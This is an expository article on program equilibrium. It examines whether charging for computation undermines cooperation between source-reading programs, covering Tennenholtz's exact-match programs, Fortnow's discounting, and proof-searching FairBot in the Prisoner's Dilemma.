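# Costly computation as an objection to program equilibrium

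## The objection: reading another program's code is not free

Program equilibrium is a game theory concept for players who act through computer programs that can read each other's source code before acting. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) introduced the concept and showed that it makes cooperation stable between two self-interested players who meet only once, in a game where ordinary theory predicts that both will defect. Tennenholtz treats reading the other program as free. Separately, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass built a version of game theory in which the computation a strategy needs reduces the player's payoff. Inspecting an opponent takes more computation than not inspecting it, so under their theory a player might do better by submitting a program that skips the inspection, and cooperation might then break down.

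### Programs as strategies

The standard test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, once and at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, gives it these payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

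A player scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, although it gives each player 1 point and mutual cooperation would give each 3.

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of picking an action directly. The program receives the other program's source code as input and outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1.

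The definition has hardly changed since. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) has the same one in words, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write it out as

$$U_i(\pi_1, \pi_2) = u_i(a_1, a_2),$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the programs and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the actions they output. Running time appears nowhere on the right-hand side. The programs have to halt when they run on each other (Tennenholtz guarantees this by allowing only programs without loops), but a program that decides in one step earns exactly as much as one that takes the same action after a trillion steps.

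This literature relies mostly on three kinds of program. An exact-match program cooperates only if the opponent's source code is a specified text, usually its own. FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. A simulating program, the kind used in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), runs the opponent's code to find out what it will do and responds to the result. The natural comparisons are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects, both without reading the opponent's code.

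### Charging for computation

In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), Halpern and Pass describe what they call a machine game, which they first developed in a 2008 draft, *Game Theory with Costly Computation*. Each player chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. The machine receives the player's type (their private information) and some random bits, and outputs an action. A complexity function assigns a number to each combination of machine and input. That number can represent running time, memory, program length, or the trouble of switching away from a familiar strategy.

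Player $i$'s utility is a function $u_i(\vec{t}, \vec{a}, \vec{c})$ of everyone's types, everyone's actions and the complexities of all the machines. It includes the other players' complexities so that it can represent a player who cares about finishing first. In the simplest case, the function subtracts the complexity of the player's own machine from the payoff, so a player who gets 3 from the actions and whose machine has complexity $c$ ends up with $3 - c$. Nash equilibrium is defined as usual, except that players choose machines instead of strategies.

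In their opening example, a single player sees a random odd $n$-bit number and is asked whether it is prime. A right answer pays 2 dollars, a wrong answer loses 1000, and giving up pays 1. If computation is free, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. If computation isn't free, the player should give up whenever the calculation costs more than 1 dollar, because a right answer pays only 1 dollar more than giving up. Guessing rarely helps, since a guess beats giving up only if its chance of being right is above 1001 in 1002.

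Halpern and Pass add a remark about this game that matters a good deal for program equilibrium. The primality test is worth running only while the player is unsure of the answer. If the number is always the same prime, and the player has enough experience of the game to know it is prime, the best machine outputs "prime" without testing anything and collects the full 2 dollars with almost no computation.

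Rock-paper-scissors shows that a penalty for computation can remove every equilibrium from a game. Without the penalty, the only equilibrium has both players choosing each move with probability one third. Halpern and Pass give a deterministic machine complexity 1 and a randomizing machine complexity 2, and subtract the complexity from the payoff. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well on average as any mixture, and its penalty is smaller, so nobody randomizes in equilibrium. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one of them can do better by switching, so that isn't an equilibrium either. Any penalty $\epsilon > 0$ for randomizing has the same effect (Halpern and Pass, 2019, *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*).

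The problem remains even if players can do some computation without penalty. Halpern and Pass consider a variant in which the first 10,000 steps carry no penalty but later steps do. A machine that tosses at most $T$ fair coins can produce only probabilities of the form $m/2^T$, which never equal one third, so players still can't use the exact equilibrium strategy. They can get very close to it, and Halpern and Pass accept such near-equilibria as useful guidance. Halpern and Pass also prove that an equilibrium always exists if randomizing carries no penalty and there are finitely many deterministic machines to mix over. The Prisoner's Dilemma avoids this problem because two DefectBots remain in equilibrium as long as no other program has a smaller computation penalty, though the penalty could undermine cooperation.

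But a penalty for computation can also support cooperation, as Halpern and Pass's third example shows. Suppose the players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma for a known number of rounds $N$. Halpern and Pass use their own payoffs here, with 3 each for mutual cooperation, −3 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and −5 for a lone cooperator. Ordinary game theory predicts defection throughout, because both players will defect in the last round, therefore also in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

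Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains $5 - 3 = 2$. But a machine needs memory to count the rounds. Let $\delta$ be the factor by which payoffs shrink with each further round, so that the last-round gain is worth $2\delta^N$. If using that memory reduces the machine's payoff by at least $2\delta^N$, counting brings no net gain.

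The remaining deviations use no memory. A machine that defects in a round $k$ before the last gains $2\delta^k$ and then loses at least $6\delta^{k+1}$ when tit for tat retaliates. A machine without memory can't defect only in the last round, so any chance of defecting then brings a chance of defecting earlier. Halpern and Pass show that such machines lose on balance when $0.5 < \delta < 1$ and $N > 2$. Under those conditions a pair of tit-for-tat machines is an equilibrium. With $\delta = 0.9$ the required memory cost is about 0.70 for ten rounds and about 0.01 for fifty, so any positive cost is enough if the game is long enough.

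This works because tit for tat is simpler than the clever alternative, so the cost falls on the deviation. In a program game, the cost usually falls on the cooperative program, because it has to inspect the other program's code and the tempting alternative does less.

### A budget is not a price

Halpern and Pass trace two different ways of limiting a player's computation, each to a paper from the 1980s. Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) puts a ceiling on the complexity of the strategies that players may use. Even a very high ceiling is enough to justify cooperation in the finitely repeated game. The ceiling acts as a budget, since players lose no payoff by computing up to the limit but cannot compute beyond it.

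In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) has players choose finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. He instead lowers a player's payoff slightly in every period for each state the machine keeps, whether or not the machine ever uses it. This reduction is infinitesimal, so players care first about their average payoff, and the number of states only breaks ties.

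Even so, the results are very different. Rubinstein observes that restricting players to finite automata alone leaves an extensive set of equilibrium payoffs in the infinitely repeated game. This is close to the usual folk theorem, under which any payoffs can arise in some equilibrium if each player gets more than the level the other players can hold them to. Adding the fee rules out full cooperation under Rubinstein's solution concept, which requires each machine to stay optimal at every stage of play. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) then analyzes the Nash equilibria of games of this type. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) summarizes the finding that the equilibrium payoffs are only part of what the folk theorem allows.

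Tit for tat is one of the strategies ruled out in Rubinstein's model, where it needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. When two such machines meet, they cooperate forever and never enter the punishing state, so each player can delete that state and avoid the penalty for it without losing anything. Halpern and Pass find that tit for tat survives in a finite game rather than an infinite one, partly because they supply the opponent's last move as an input, so their version needs only one state and no memory. Whether penalizing complexity helps or hurts cooperation therefore depends heavily on what counts as complexity.

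The same distinction applies to programs that read each other. A program with a budget of a million steps can use them all without reducing its owner's payoff, unless each step carries a penalty. Proving that an inspection fits within the budget shows that the program can carry it out, but not that anyone would choose to accept the penalty.

### Two forms of the objection

One form of the objection is that the check may be infeasible because it takes too long to run. A program might need to search a huge number of possible proofs or simulate a slow opponent. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* cites potentially long run times as a problem with a program that simulates its opponent. Fortnow makes a similar point with chess, where perfect play is the only equilibrium if computation is free, but neither people nor computers play perfectly. Feasibility is a matter of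 degree, and faster hardware, a better algorithm, or a proof that the check is short can help.

The other form of the objection concerns incentives, and faster hardware only shrinks it. To test whether a pair of programs is an equilibrium, we hold the opponent's program fixed and ask whether the player has a better reply. Fixing the program also fixes the result of inspecting it, so the player is like someone who already knows that the number is prime. If the inspection would succeed and lead to cooperation, the player can skip the check by submitting CooperateBot, which takes the same action without inspecting anything. If the opponent still cooperates, the player now gets 3 instead of $3 - c$, which is better for every positive $c$. Once one player has switched to CooperateBot, the other can switch to DefectBot and get 4.

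Rubinstein had noticed the same effect in repeated games. If maintaining a threat takes resources and nobody carries it out in equilibrium, a player does better without it unless the machinery has some other use.

A smaller example from Halpern and Pass shows this for reading in particular. An agent has to guess a hidden bit from a series of noisy signals, and each signal it reads lowers its payoff by $c$. After a certain number of signals, another one would improve the guess too little to make up for $c$, so the agent stops reading. A player in a program equilibrium has nothing left to learn about the opponent, so if information is the only reason to read the opponent's code, the player does best to read none of it.

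It doesn't follow that every program equilibrium collapses. The opponent's program reads too, and it may respond to the fact that the player has skipped the check. Write $u(p)$ for the payoff that program $p$ earns from the actions, given the opponent's program, and $c(p)$ for its running cost. An equilibrium that holds when computation is free survives a price if, for each player's program $p$ and every alternative $p'$,

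$$u(p) - u(p') \geq c(p) - c(p').$$

The left side is what the player loses by switching, once the opponent's program has responded. The right side is what the player saves. Only cheaper programs need testing, because a program that costs as much or more saves nothing, and the original equilibrium already guarantees that switching doesn't raise $u$. So the general test is whether every cheaper program loses at least as much from the opponent's response as it saves in running cost. (If the two are exactly equal, the player is indifferent.)

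In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the opponent's program cooperates with CooperateBot, a player loses nothing by skipping the check, so cooperation fails the test at any positive running cost. If the opponent's program defects against every program with a lower running cost, a player who switches to one gets at most 1 and so loses at least 2, which means cooperation can survive a substantial running cost. But DefectBot earns at least 1 against any program, so if it costs nothing to run, the running cost cannot exceed 2 in an equilibrium where both players cooperate.

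The most that anyone can gain by switching programs is the running cost $c$, so a pair of programs that fails the test by a small margin is still an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, with $\epsilon = c$. Halpern and Pass defend such equilibria on the grounds that people won't bother to change strategy for a tiny gain, and they show how to include this reluctance in the complexity function as a charge for switching. They find the defense most appealing when the recommended program is freely available, on a web page for example, and any alternative takes work to implement. That seems to describe some situations in which people would submit programs. But it is an extra assumption about the effort of writing programs, and without it players still have an incentive to skip reading the other program's code.

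### Whose objection it is

Halpern and Pass did not direct any of this at program equilibrium, and their 2014 paper neither discusses it nor cites Tennenholtz. In their basic model the machines run in isolation, so a machine's output and the complexity of its run don't depend on which machine the other player chose. They later let machines exchange messages through a mediator, but the machines still don't receive each other's source code. Tennenholtz cites Neyman and Rubinstein as earlier work with mostly superficial similarities to his own, and in his model comparing two programs does not reduce a player's payoff.

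Nobody appears to have published the full argument as an objection to program equilibrium. Fortnow probably comes closest, by discounting payoffs in a program game according to running time. In one of Fortnow's examples, a player gains by acting at once instead of checking, but the example explains a condition in a positive theorem, and Fortnow cites Halpern and Pass only for their work on mediators. The argument is best described as an application of Halpern and Pass's framework with one change, which is to make the opponent's source code part of the machine's input so that the complexity function can account for the computation used to read it.

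Halpern and Pass also assume that players already know what each machine costs to run, and they assign no cost to working out which machine is best. They list this simplification as a problem for future work. The incentive form of the objection depends on it, because a player can safely skip the check only after learning that it would succeed and that the opponent's program would tolerate the shortcut. If finding that out also had a cost, the shortcut would save less than $c$, and might save nothing.

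## Programs that cooperate only with an exact copy

An exact-match program only compares its opponent's text with its own, without working out what the opponent would do. Players have little reason to delete the comparison to save computation, because doing so changes their program's text and the opponent's program then defects.

### Tennenholtz's construction

The idea behind Tennenholtz's program predates the term "program equilibrium". *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces it to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Their programs reproduced their own source code to compare it with the opponent's. Tennenholtz instead lets every program read the source code of all the programs, including its own.

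The same idea works for any finite game with any number of players, if the program contains a table. The table lists the action (or random mixture of actions) each player should take if everyone submits this program, and what the others should do to hold down the payoff of a player who submits something else. Because the text is the same for every player, the program uses its owner's number to find the right entry. When the program runs, it compares every other player's text with its own. If player 3's text differs, for example, it plays its part in punishing player 3 and stops. If all the texts match, it plays the agreed action.

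Tennenholtz's folk theorem is that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. Feasible means that the players can produce them by choosing actions, or mixtures of actions, independently of one another. Individually rational means that each player $i$ gets at least

$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i}),$$

which is the lowest payoff the others can hold player $i$ to when player $i$ responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma $v_i = 1$, because a player facing a defector can always defect too. The theorem therefore covers lopsided deals as well as mutual cooperation. If the row player always cooperates and the column player cooperates half the time, they average 1.5 and 3.5, and a program that implements this deal and defects against any other text is in equilibrium with itself.

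Without Tennenholtz's ban on loops, two programs could each begin by simulating the other and never reach an action. Exact matching needs no loop in Tennenholtz's language because comparing two files is a single built-in operation. A real computer has to compare two matching texts piece by piece, and this work would reduce a player's payoff if computation counted against it.

### Fortnow's price on every step

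Fortnow drops the ban on loops and charges for running time instead. Players may submit any Turing machine. If player $i$'s program takes $t_i$ steps to output its action, the player receives

$$\delta^{t_i} u_i(a_1, a_2), \qquad 0 < \delta < 1.$$

A player whose program never outputs an action gets zero. If the opponent's program does halt, the opponent gets the best payoff its action could have earned, discounted for its own steps. Payoffs in the underlying game can't be negative, because discounting a loss would reward a slow program. Halpern and Pass's utility functions are general enough to include this kind of discount, which multiplies the payoff instead of subtracting from it.

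In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) justify exponential discounting because it makes an extra thousand steps shrink the payoff by the same proportion whenever they occur. They discount each player's payoff only for the steps of that player's own program, because a player whose program finishes early can use the remaining time for something else.

Fortnow then proves a folk theorem for two players. A player's pure minimax is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold them to with one fixed action, which for player 1 is $\min_{a_2} \max_{a_1} u_1(a_1, a_2)$. The theorem requires nonnegative payoffs and a "non-empty interior", meaning each player has some outcome with a payoff above their pure minimax. If a shared lottery over pairs of actions gives each player at least their pure minimax on average, then for every $\epsilon > 0$ there is some $\delta < 1$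 at which the program game has a Nash equilibrium that gives each player within $\epsilon$ of their average payoff from the lottery.

To prove this, Fortnow first adjusts the lottery slightly, so that both players get clearly more than their minimax and every probability is a multiple of $1/2^n$. Each string of $n$ bits can then stand for a pair of actions. Each player picks a random string and writes it into the program. The program does the following:

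1. It compares the opponent's text with the text it expects, apart from the random string.
2. If they match, it combines the two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, and plays its part of the resulting pair of actions. The result is uniformly random if either string is, so neither player can tilt the lottery.
3. If they don't match, it simulates the opponent's program, waits for its action, and picks the reply that leaves the opponent with the least.

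A deviator whose program never halts gets zero. One whose program halts gets at most the pure minimax, because the punishing program's reply can depend on the deviator's action. The agreed play gives a higher payoff than the minimax by a fixed margin, so if $\delta$ is close enough to 1, the payoff lost to discounting while the programs compare texts is smaller than that margin. The result is an exact Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't rely on players ignoring small gains.

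(Fortnow states the interior condition for each player separately, but the proof uses a lottery that gives both players more than their minimax at once. Some constant-sum games meet the stated condition and have no such lottery. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one, since mutual cooperation gives both players 3.)

### Why skipping the check fails

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can agree on mutual cooperation, so they need no lottery. A player who switches to CooperateBot to avoid computing the comparison gets 0, because the texts no longer match and the other program defects. Switching to DefectBot gets 1, and no other program that takes less computation than the comparison can get more.

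If the comparison takes $t$ steps, cooperation therefore holds as long as

$$3\delta^t \geq 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad t \leq \frac{\ln 3}{-\ln \delta},$$

ignoring the step or so that DefectBot itself needs. Fortnow suggests $\delta = 1 - 10^{-12}$ as a rough value for the technology of 2008, which allows about 1.1 trillion steps. A program of 10,000 characters that spends ten steps on each would use 100,000 steps and lower its owner's payoff from 3 to about 2.9999997.

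The figure of 1.1 trillion shouldn't be taken too literally. On a computer that runs a trillion steps a second, this $\delta$ reduces the payoff by 63 percent every second, while at an interest rate of 5 percent a year a payoff takes about 22 years to lose two thirds of its value. The limit also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Duclaux and colleagues point out that in any Prisoner's Dilemma a deviator gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, so under discounting the limit depends on the ratio between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Adding 10 points to every payoff makes the ratio 13 to 11 and cuts the limit to about 170 billion steps, although ordinary game theory treats the two games as the same. If the penalty for computation is subtracted from the payoff instead, the condition is $c \leq 2$ with or without the extra points. Under either kind of penalty,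 though, comparing two texts of ordinary length is very unlikely to make deviation profitable.

Requiring an exact copy prevents players from improving their program as well as from taking shortcuts. A program that makes the same comparison in half the steps has a different text, so a player who switches to it gets punished unless the other player switches too. Two players could be stuck with a program that counts to a billion before acting, because neither could safely remove the counting alone.

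Simulating a deviator may take a long time, or never finish, but this doesn't lower payoffs in equilibrium because no one deviates there. Fortnow reduces a player's payoff for the steps their program runs, and the punishing code doesn't run when the texts match. Rubinstein also reduced payoffs for states that a player's automaton never used, which gave players a reason to delete their punishments. Penalizing program length would give players a similar reason here, but deleting the punishment would also change the text, so the programs would no longer match. A player would delete it only if the shorter program saved at least 2 points.

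### A game with no margin

The objection does succeed when a player has nothing to lose from being punished. Fortnow gives this example, with the row player's payoff first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **D** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 chooses the row and can never get more than 1. Playing U guarantees 1 whatever player 2 does. The game therefore has an empty interior, and Fortnow's theorem doesn't apply.

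The players can reach the payoffs (1, 3) if player 2 plays R and player 1 plays U two thirds of the time. Both get at least their minimax of 1, so by Tennenholtz's theorem this is an equilibrium when computation takes no time. But with any discounting, player 1 does better by submitting a program that plays U immediately, because comparing texts takes extra steps and punishment can't push player 1's payoff below 1. So in equilibrium player 1's program has to act immediately, without reading player 2's program. Player 2's average can be near 3 only if player 1 sometimes plays U, but player 2 gains by playing L against a program that sometimes plays U and never reads the other program. So no equilibrium has payoffs close to (1, 3), however near $\delta$ is to 1.

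The game still has an equilibrium in which player 1 plays U, player 2 plays L, and neither program checks anything. Costly computation removes the arrangement in which player 2 gives up the chance of a payoff of 5.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has similar cases at the edge of what the folk theorem allows. Suppose the row player always cooperates and the column player cooperates only a third of the time. The row player then averages exactly 1, and would rather submit DefectBot if running the comparison reduces its payoff at all. But a deal slightly more generous to the row player gives it a little more than 1, and remains an equilibrium if the reduction is small enough. In Fortnow's example, by contrast, no deal gives player 1 more than 1.

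### When a price helps, and when it shortens the search

Discounting can also produce an equilibrium in a game that has none when computation time doesn't affect payoffs. In the Largest Integer game, each player names an integer. The player with the larger integer wins 100, and each player gets 50 if they tie. The game has no Nash equilibrium, because whatever one player does, the other can name a number large enough to win almost every time. Fortnow notes that it has no program equilibrium in Tennenholtz's model either, for similar reasons.

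Fortnow's program for this game outputs 1 if the opponent's program has the same text as its own. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program and outputs that program's number plus one. Two copies tie and get almost 50 each. A deviator gets nothing, because its program either halts and is outbid or runs forever. The argument depends little on the size of $\delta$, but it needs the rule that a program that never halts earns zero. That rule is natural under discounting, since $\delta^t$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

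Reading the other program is also essential. Fortnow and Santhanam study the same game with discounting but without access to the opponent's code. In their equilibria, no fixed alternative program brings a gain as the discount rates approach zero. Every such equilibrium gives both players a payoff of zero in the limit, because they use up their payoffs computing and writing down enormous numbers.

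In chess, computation has a different role because the player learns something new from it. Fortnow sets the payoffs at 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss, so that losing is better than never finishing. With a discount factor of $\delta = 1 - 10^{-12}$, a player who searches for more than about 4.6 trillion steps and then wins gets less than a player who resigns at once. Fortnow assumes that there is no fast way to play perfectly. Perfect play is then no longer an equilibrium, although it is the only one when computation time doesn't reduce payoffs. Fortnow expects players to search a few moves ahead, estimate the value of the position, and stop when the loss from discounting would outweigh the benefit of more searching. Fortnow doesn't prove this, but it is close to how people and chess programs play.

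### One changed character

Requiring an exact copy excludes programs that use less computation, but it also excludes programs that would have cooperated. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, observes that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though comments don't affect what a program does. Two exact-match programs also defect against each other if one is in Python and the other in C++. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe the same result when someone from a different community writes a slightly different version.

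A mismatch can be even worse with Fortnow's programs. If two players submit slightly different versions, each program detects the difference and starts simulating the other, so neither halts. Both players then get zero, whereas mutual defection would have given them 1 each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs could avoid this by defecting as soon as they detect a mismatch, since defection is the right punishment whatever the deviator does.

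Exact matching works only if the players have agreed on a text beforehand. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) consider giving the program a list of texts to accept. They regard this as a patch, because someone still has to work out in advance which programs belong on the list. If computation reduced players' payoffs, they would also switch to the listed program that used the least of it, so cooperation would last only if that program still defected against every program not on the list.

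A program could check whether the other program behaves the same way, rather than whether its text is identical. In *Program Equilibrium — A Program Reasoning Approach*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) conclude that no realistic programming language could offer a test for identical behavior. They instead use a much simpler language, in which strategies are decision trees with conditions on the other players' behavior. Even there, checking whether a consistent outcome exists is NP-complete, which usually means that the hardest cases take impractically long. A looser test may therefore take far more computation than comparing texts.

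A looser test than exact matching may also accept programs that don't check anything. FairBot, the first alternative that Barasz and colleagues propose, doesn't depend on the opponent's exact text, but it cooperates with CooperateBot, which exact matching rejects. They regard this as FairBot's main shortcoming and prefer PrudentBot, a stricter proof-based program that defects against CooperateBot.

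## Programs that search for a proof of cooperation

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Searching for that proof can take far longer than comparing two texts, which raises the feasibility form of the objection. FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which raises the incentive form.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Barasz and colleagues have FairBot search for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so these axioms can express and prove claims about what a program does. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

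FairBot's action against a copy of itself is harder to work out. Each copy looks for a proof about what the other will do, but the other's action depends on its own search for a proof about the first, so the reasoning seems to go on forever. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none of them at first gave the right answer with a valid argument.

In fact the copies cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev, and it relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box P$ for "there is a proof of $P$" and $\vdash P$ for the fact that the system proves $P$. Löb's theorem is

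$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } \vdash P.$$

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it can prove $P$ itself. This is surprising because it seems that a sensible system could assert this implication for any statement, yet it can prove the implication only for statements it can already prove.

Now let $P$ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If $P$ has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so $P$ is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication because it follows from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore also proves $P$, so both copies find a proof and cooperate.

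The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline it for this case roughly as follows:

1. Construct a sentence $\Psi$ that means "if this sentence is provable, the programs cooperate".
2. A proof of $\Psi$ would lead to a proof that the programs cooperate, because it would establish both $\Psi$ and the fact that $\Psi$ is provable.
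3. A proof that the programs cooperate makes them cooperate. So if $\Psi$ is provable, they cooperate, which is exactly what $\Psi$ means. Therefore $\Psi$ is true.
4. The steps so far amount to a proof of $\Psi$, so $\Psi$ is provable and the programs cooperate.

No matching argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot defects by default, without needing a proof. Critch and colleagues also study the reverse program, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which looks more generous. But two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, because the self-fulfilling proof is now a proof of defection.

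The two FairBots needn't be identical. Let $A$ mean that the first cooperates and $B$ that the second does. Their code gives $\Box A \to B$ and $\Box B \to A$, so $\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$, and Löb's theorem gives $A \wedge B$. Barasz and colleagues point out that this argument holds even when the programs are written in different languages, and for some pairs that use different proof systems.

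### Putting a limit on the search

Barasz and colleagues put no limit on the length of the proofs. No general procedure can decide whether a statement is provable, so, as Oesterheld notes, this version of FairBot isn't strictly a program. Barasz and colleagues call substituting it for a real program a "bait-and-switch". They defend this by noting that Löb's theorem has known versions for proofs of limited length, but concede that even the finite programs might need "intractably long computations". *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses the unlimited definition to present the FairBot pair as a Nash equilibrium.

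Critch worked out a limited version in detail. Let $p(k)$ be a statement about a number $k$, and let $\Box_n$ mean "provable in at most $n$ characters". If

$$\vdash \forall k \, \big(\Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \to p(k)\big),$$

then there is a threshold $\hat{k}$ such that the system proves $p(k)$ for all $k > \hat{k}$. The function $f$ has to grow fast enough. Faster than $\log k$ will do if the system can verify a proof with another proof whose length is proportional to the original.

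DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a limit of $k$ characters on the proof. Taking $p(k)$ to be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)" and $f(k) = k$, the theorem shows that two copies cooperate whenever $k$ is large enough. This works partly because the proof the programs need grows much more slowly than the limit. Once there is a general proof that covers all large $k$, applying it to a particular $k$ mostly means writing out that number, which takes about $\log k$ digits. However, the theorem doesn't specify how large $k$ has to be, and the limit restricts the proof's length without making the search reduce a program's payoff.

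### How long the search takes

The simplest way to search is to go through every string of characters in order and check whether it is a valid proof. Critch and colleagues use this method in their sample code and acknowledge that it takes time exponential in the length of the proof. They note that Oesterheld had already called this potentially prohibitive and argued that simulating the opponent is more efficient.

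The problem is severe because the code uses Python's 100 printable characters, so there are $100^n$ strings of length $n$. Even if checking a string took a single step, the 1.1 trillion steps that Fortnow's discount rate allowed for comparing texts would only be enough to check every string of up to six characters.

Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, each only has to check that proof, and they stop in a tiny fraction of a second. The time needed to check a proof grows roughly in proportion to its length.

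However, someone has to write that proof beforehand, and its details depend on how both programs work. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between fast verification and freedom in how people write their programs. So the reply assumes that the players share some standard, covering at least the proof system and the general design of the programs. This is weaker than requiring them to agree on an exact text, since an unfamiliar opponent leads to a longer search instead of certain defection. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOC programs using the search heuristics of existing proof software could cooperate on an ordinary computer. They leave open both this and how much the two programs could differ.

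Trying the right proof first also helps only if a proof exists. There is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so DUPOC(k) searches to its limit against it.

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues formalized much of this theory in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs. The formalization confirms that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate for all large $k$, and it replaces the assumption about how long it takes to verify a proof with a proved bound. Duclaux and colleagues prove what the programs do without running them, so their work doesn't test whether the search is practical. They describe the searches as finite but impractical to complete.

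Their analysis of DUPOC(k) against CUPOD(k), a case Critch and colleagues had left open, shows how this can work. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and any proof into another of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates for every $k$.

Duclaux and colleagues also show that proving that a search fails can take more characters than the search allows. Consider a program that searches for a proof, of at most $k$ characters, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding a proof would make the proved statement false, so if the proof system proves only truths, no such proof exists and the program defects. Now suppose that whenever a search with limit $k$ failed, there were a proof of at most $k$ characters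 that the program takes its default action. Then this program would have found a proof that it defects, which is a contradiction. So for at least some failed searches, any proof that the program takes its default action is longer than the limit.

This matters when one program's cooperation depends on another program's failed search. For several pairs of programs, Duclaux and colleagues can only narrow the outcome to two possibilities. Showing that the proof fits within the search limit would also answer an open question in logic about how long a proof system's shortest proof must be that the system has no contradiction provable within a given length.

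### Undercutting FairBot

Players still have an incentive to skip the check. If both submit FairBot and each search costs $c$, either player gains $c$ by switching to CooperateBot, because FairBot can easily prove that CooperateBot cooperates. The FairBot pair is therefore not an equilibrium for any positive $c$. Lowering the limit on proof length is unlikely to help, since the proof that CooperateBot cooperates is about as short as such proofs get.

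Cooperation doesn't disappear completely if players can randomize. Suppose they choose among three programs, and only FairBot costs anything to run. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | $3 - c$ | $1 - c$ | $3 - c$ |

FairBot does better than CooperateBot only against DefectBot, where it gets 1 more point before the search cost $c$ is subtracted. FairBot and CooperateBot therefore earn the same if the opponent submits DefectBot with probability $c$. DefectBot gets 1 point more than CooperateBot against CooperateBot or another DefectBot, and 2 points less against FairBot, so DefectBot and CooperateBot earn the same if the opponent submits FairBot with probability $1/3$. The opponent submits CooperateBot with the remaining probability, $2/3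 - c$. If both players randomize this way, all three programs earn $3 - 3c$ and neither player gains by changing programs. This equilibrium exists for any $c$ below $2/3$.

At $c = 0.1$, each player submits DefectBot 10 percent of the time, CooperateBot about 57 percent and FairBot about 33 percent. Both cooperate in 81 percent of games, and the average payoff is 2.7. Each player loses an average of $3c$, three times the cost of a search, whereas two FairBots would each lose only $c$.

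Randomizing works because the player no longer knows which program the opponent has submitted, so it can be worth paying to find out.

Both players submitting DefectBot is also an equilibrium. If computation does not reduce payoffs, a player facing DefectBot gets 1 from either DefectBot or FairBot, so switching to FairBot loses nothing. If computation reduces FairBot's payoff by $c$, FairBot gets only $1 - c$, and switching from DefectBot to any of the other programs considered here lowers the player's payoff. For $c$ below $2/3$, there is a third equilibrium in which each player submits DefectBot with probability $1 - c/2$ and FairBot otherwise, with an expected payoff of only 1.

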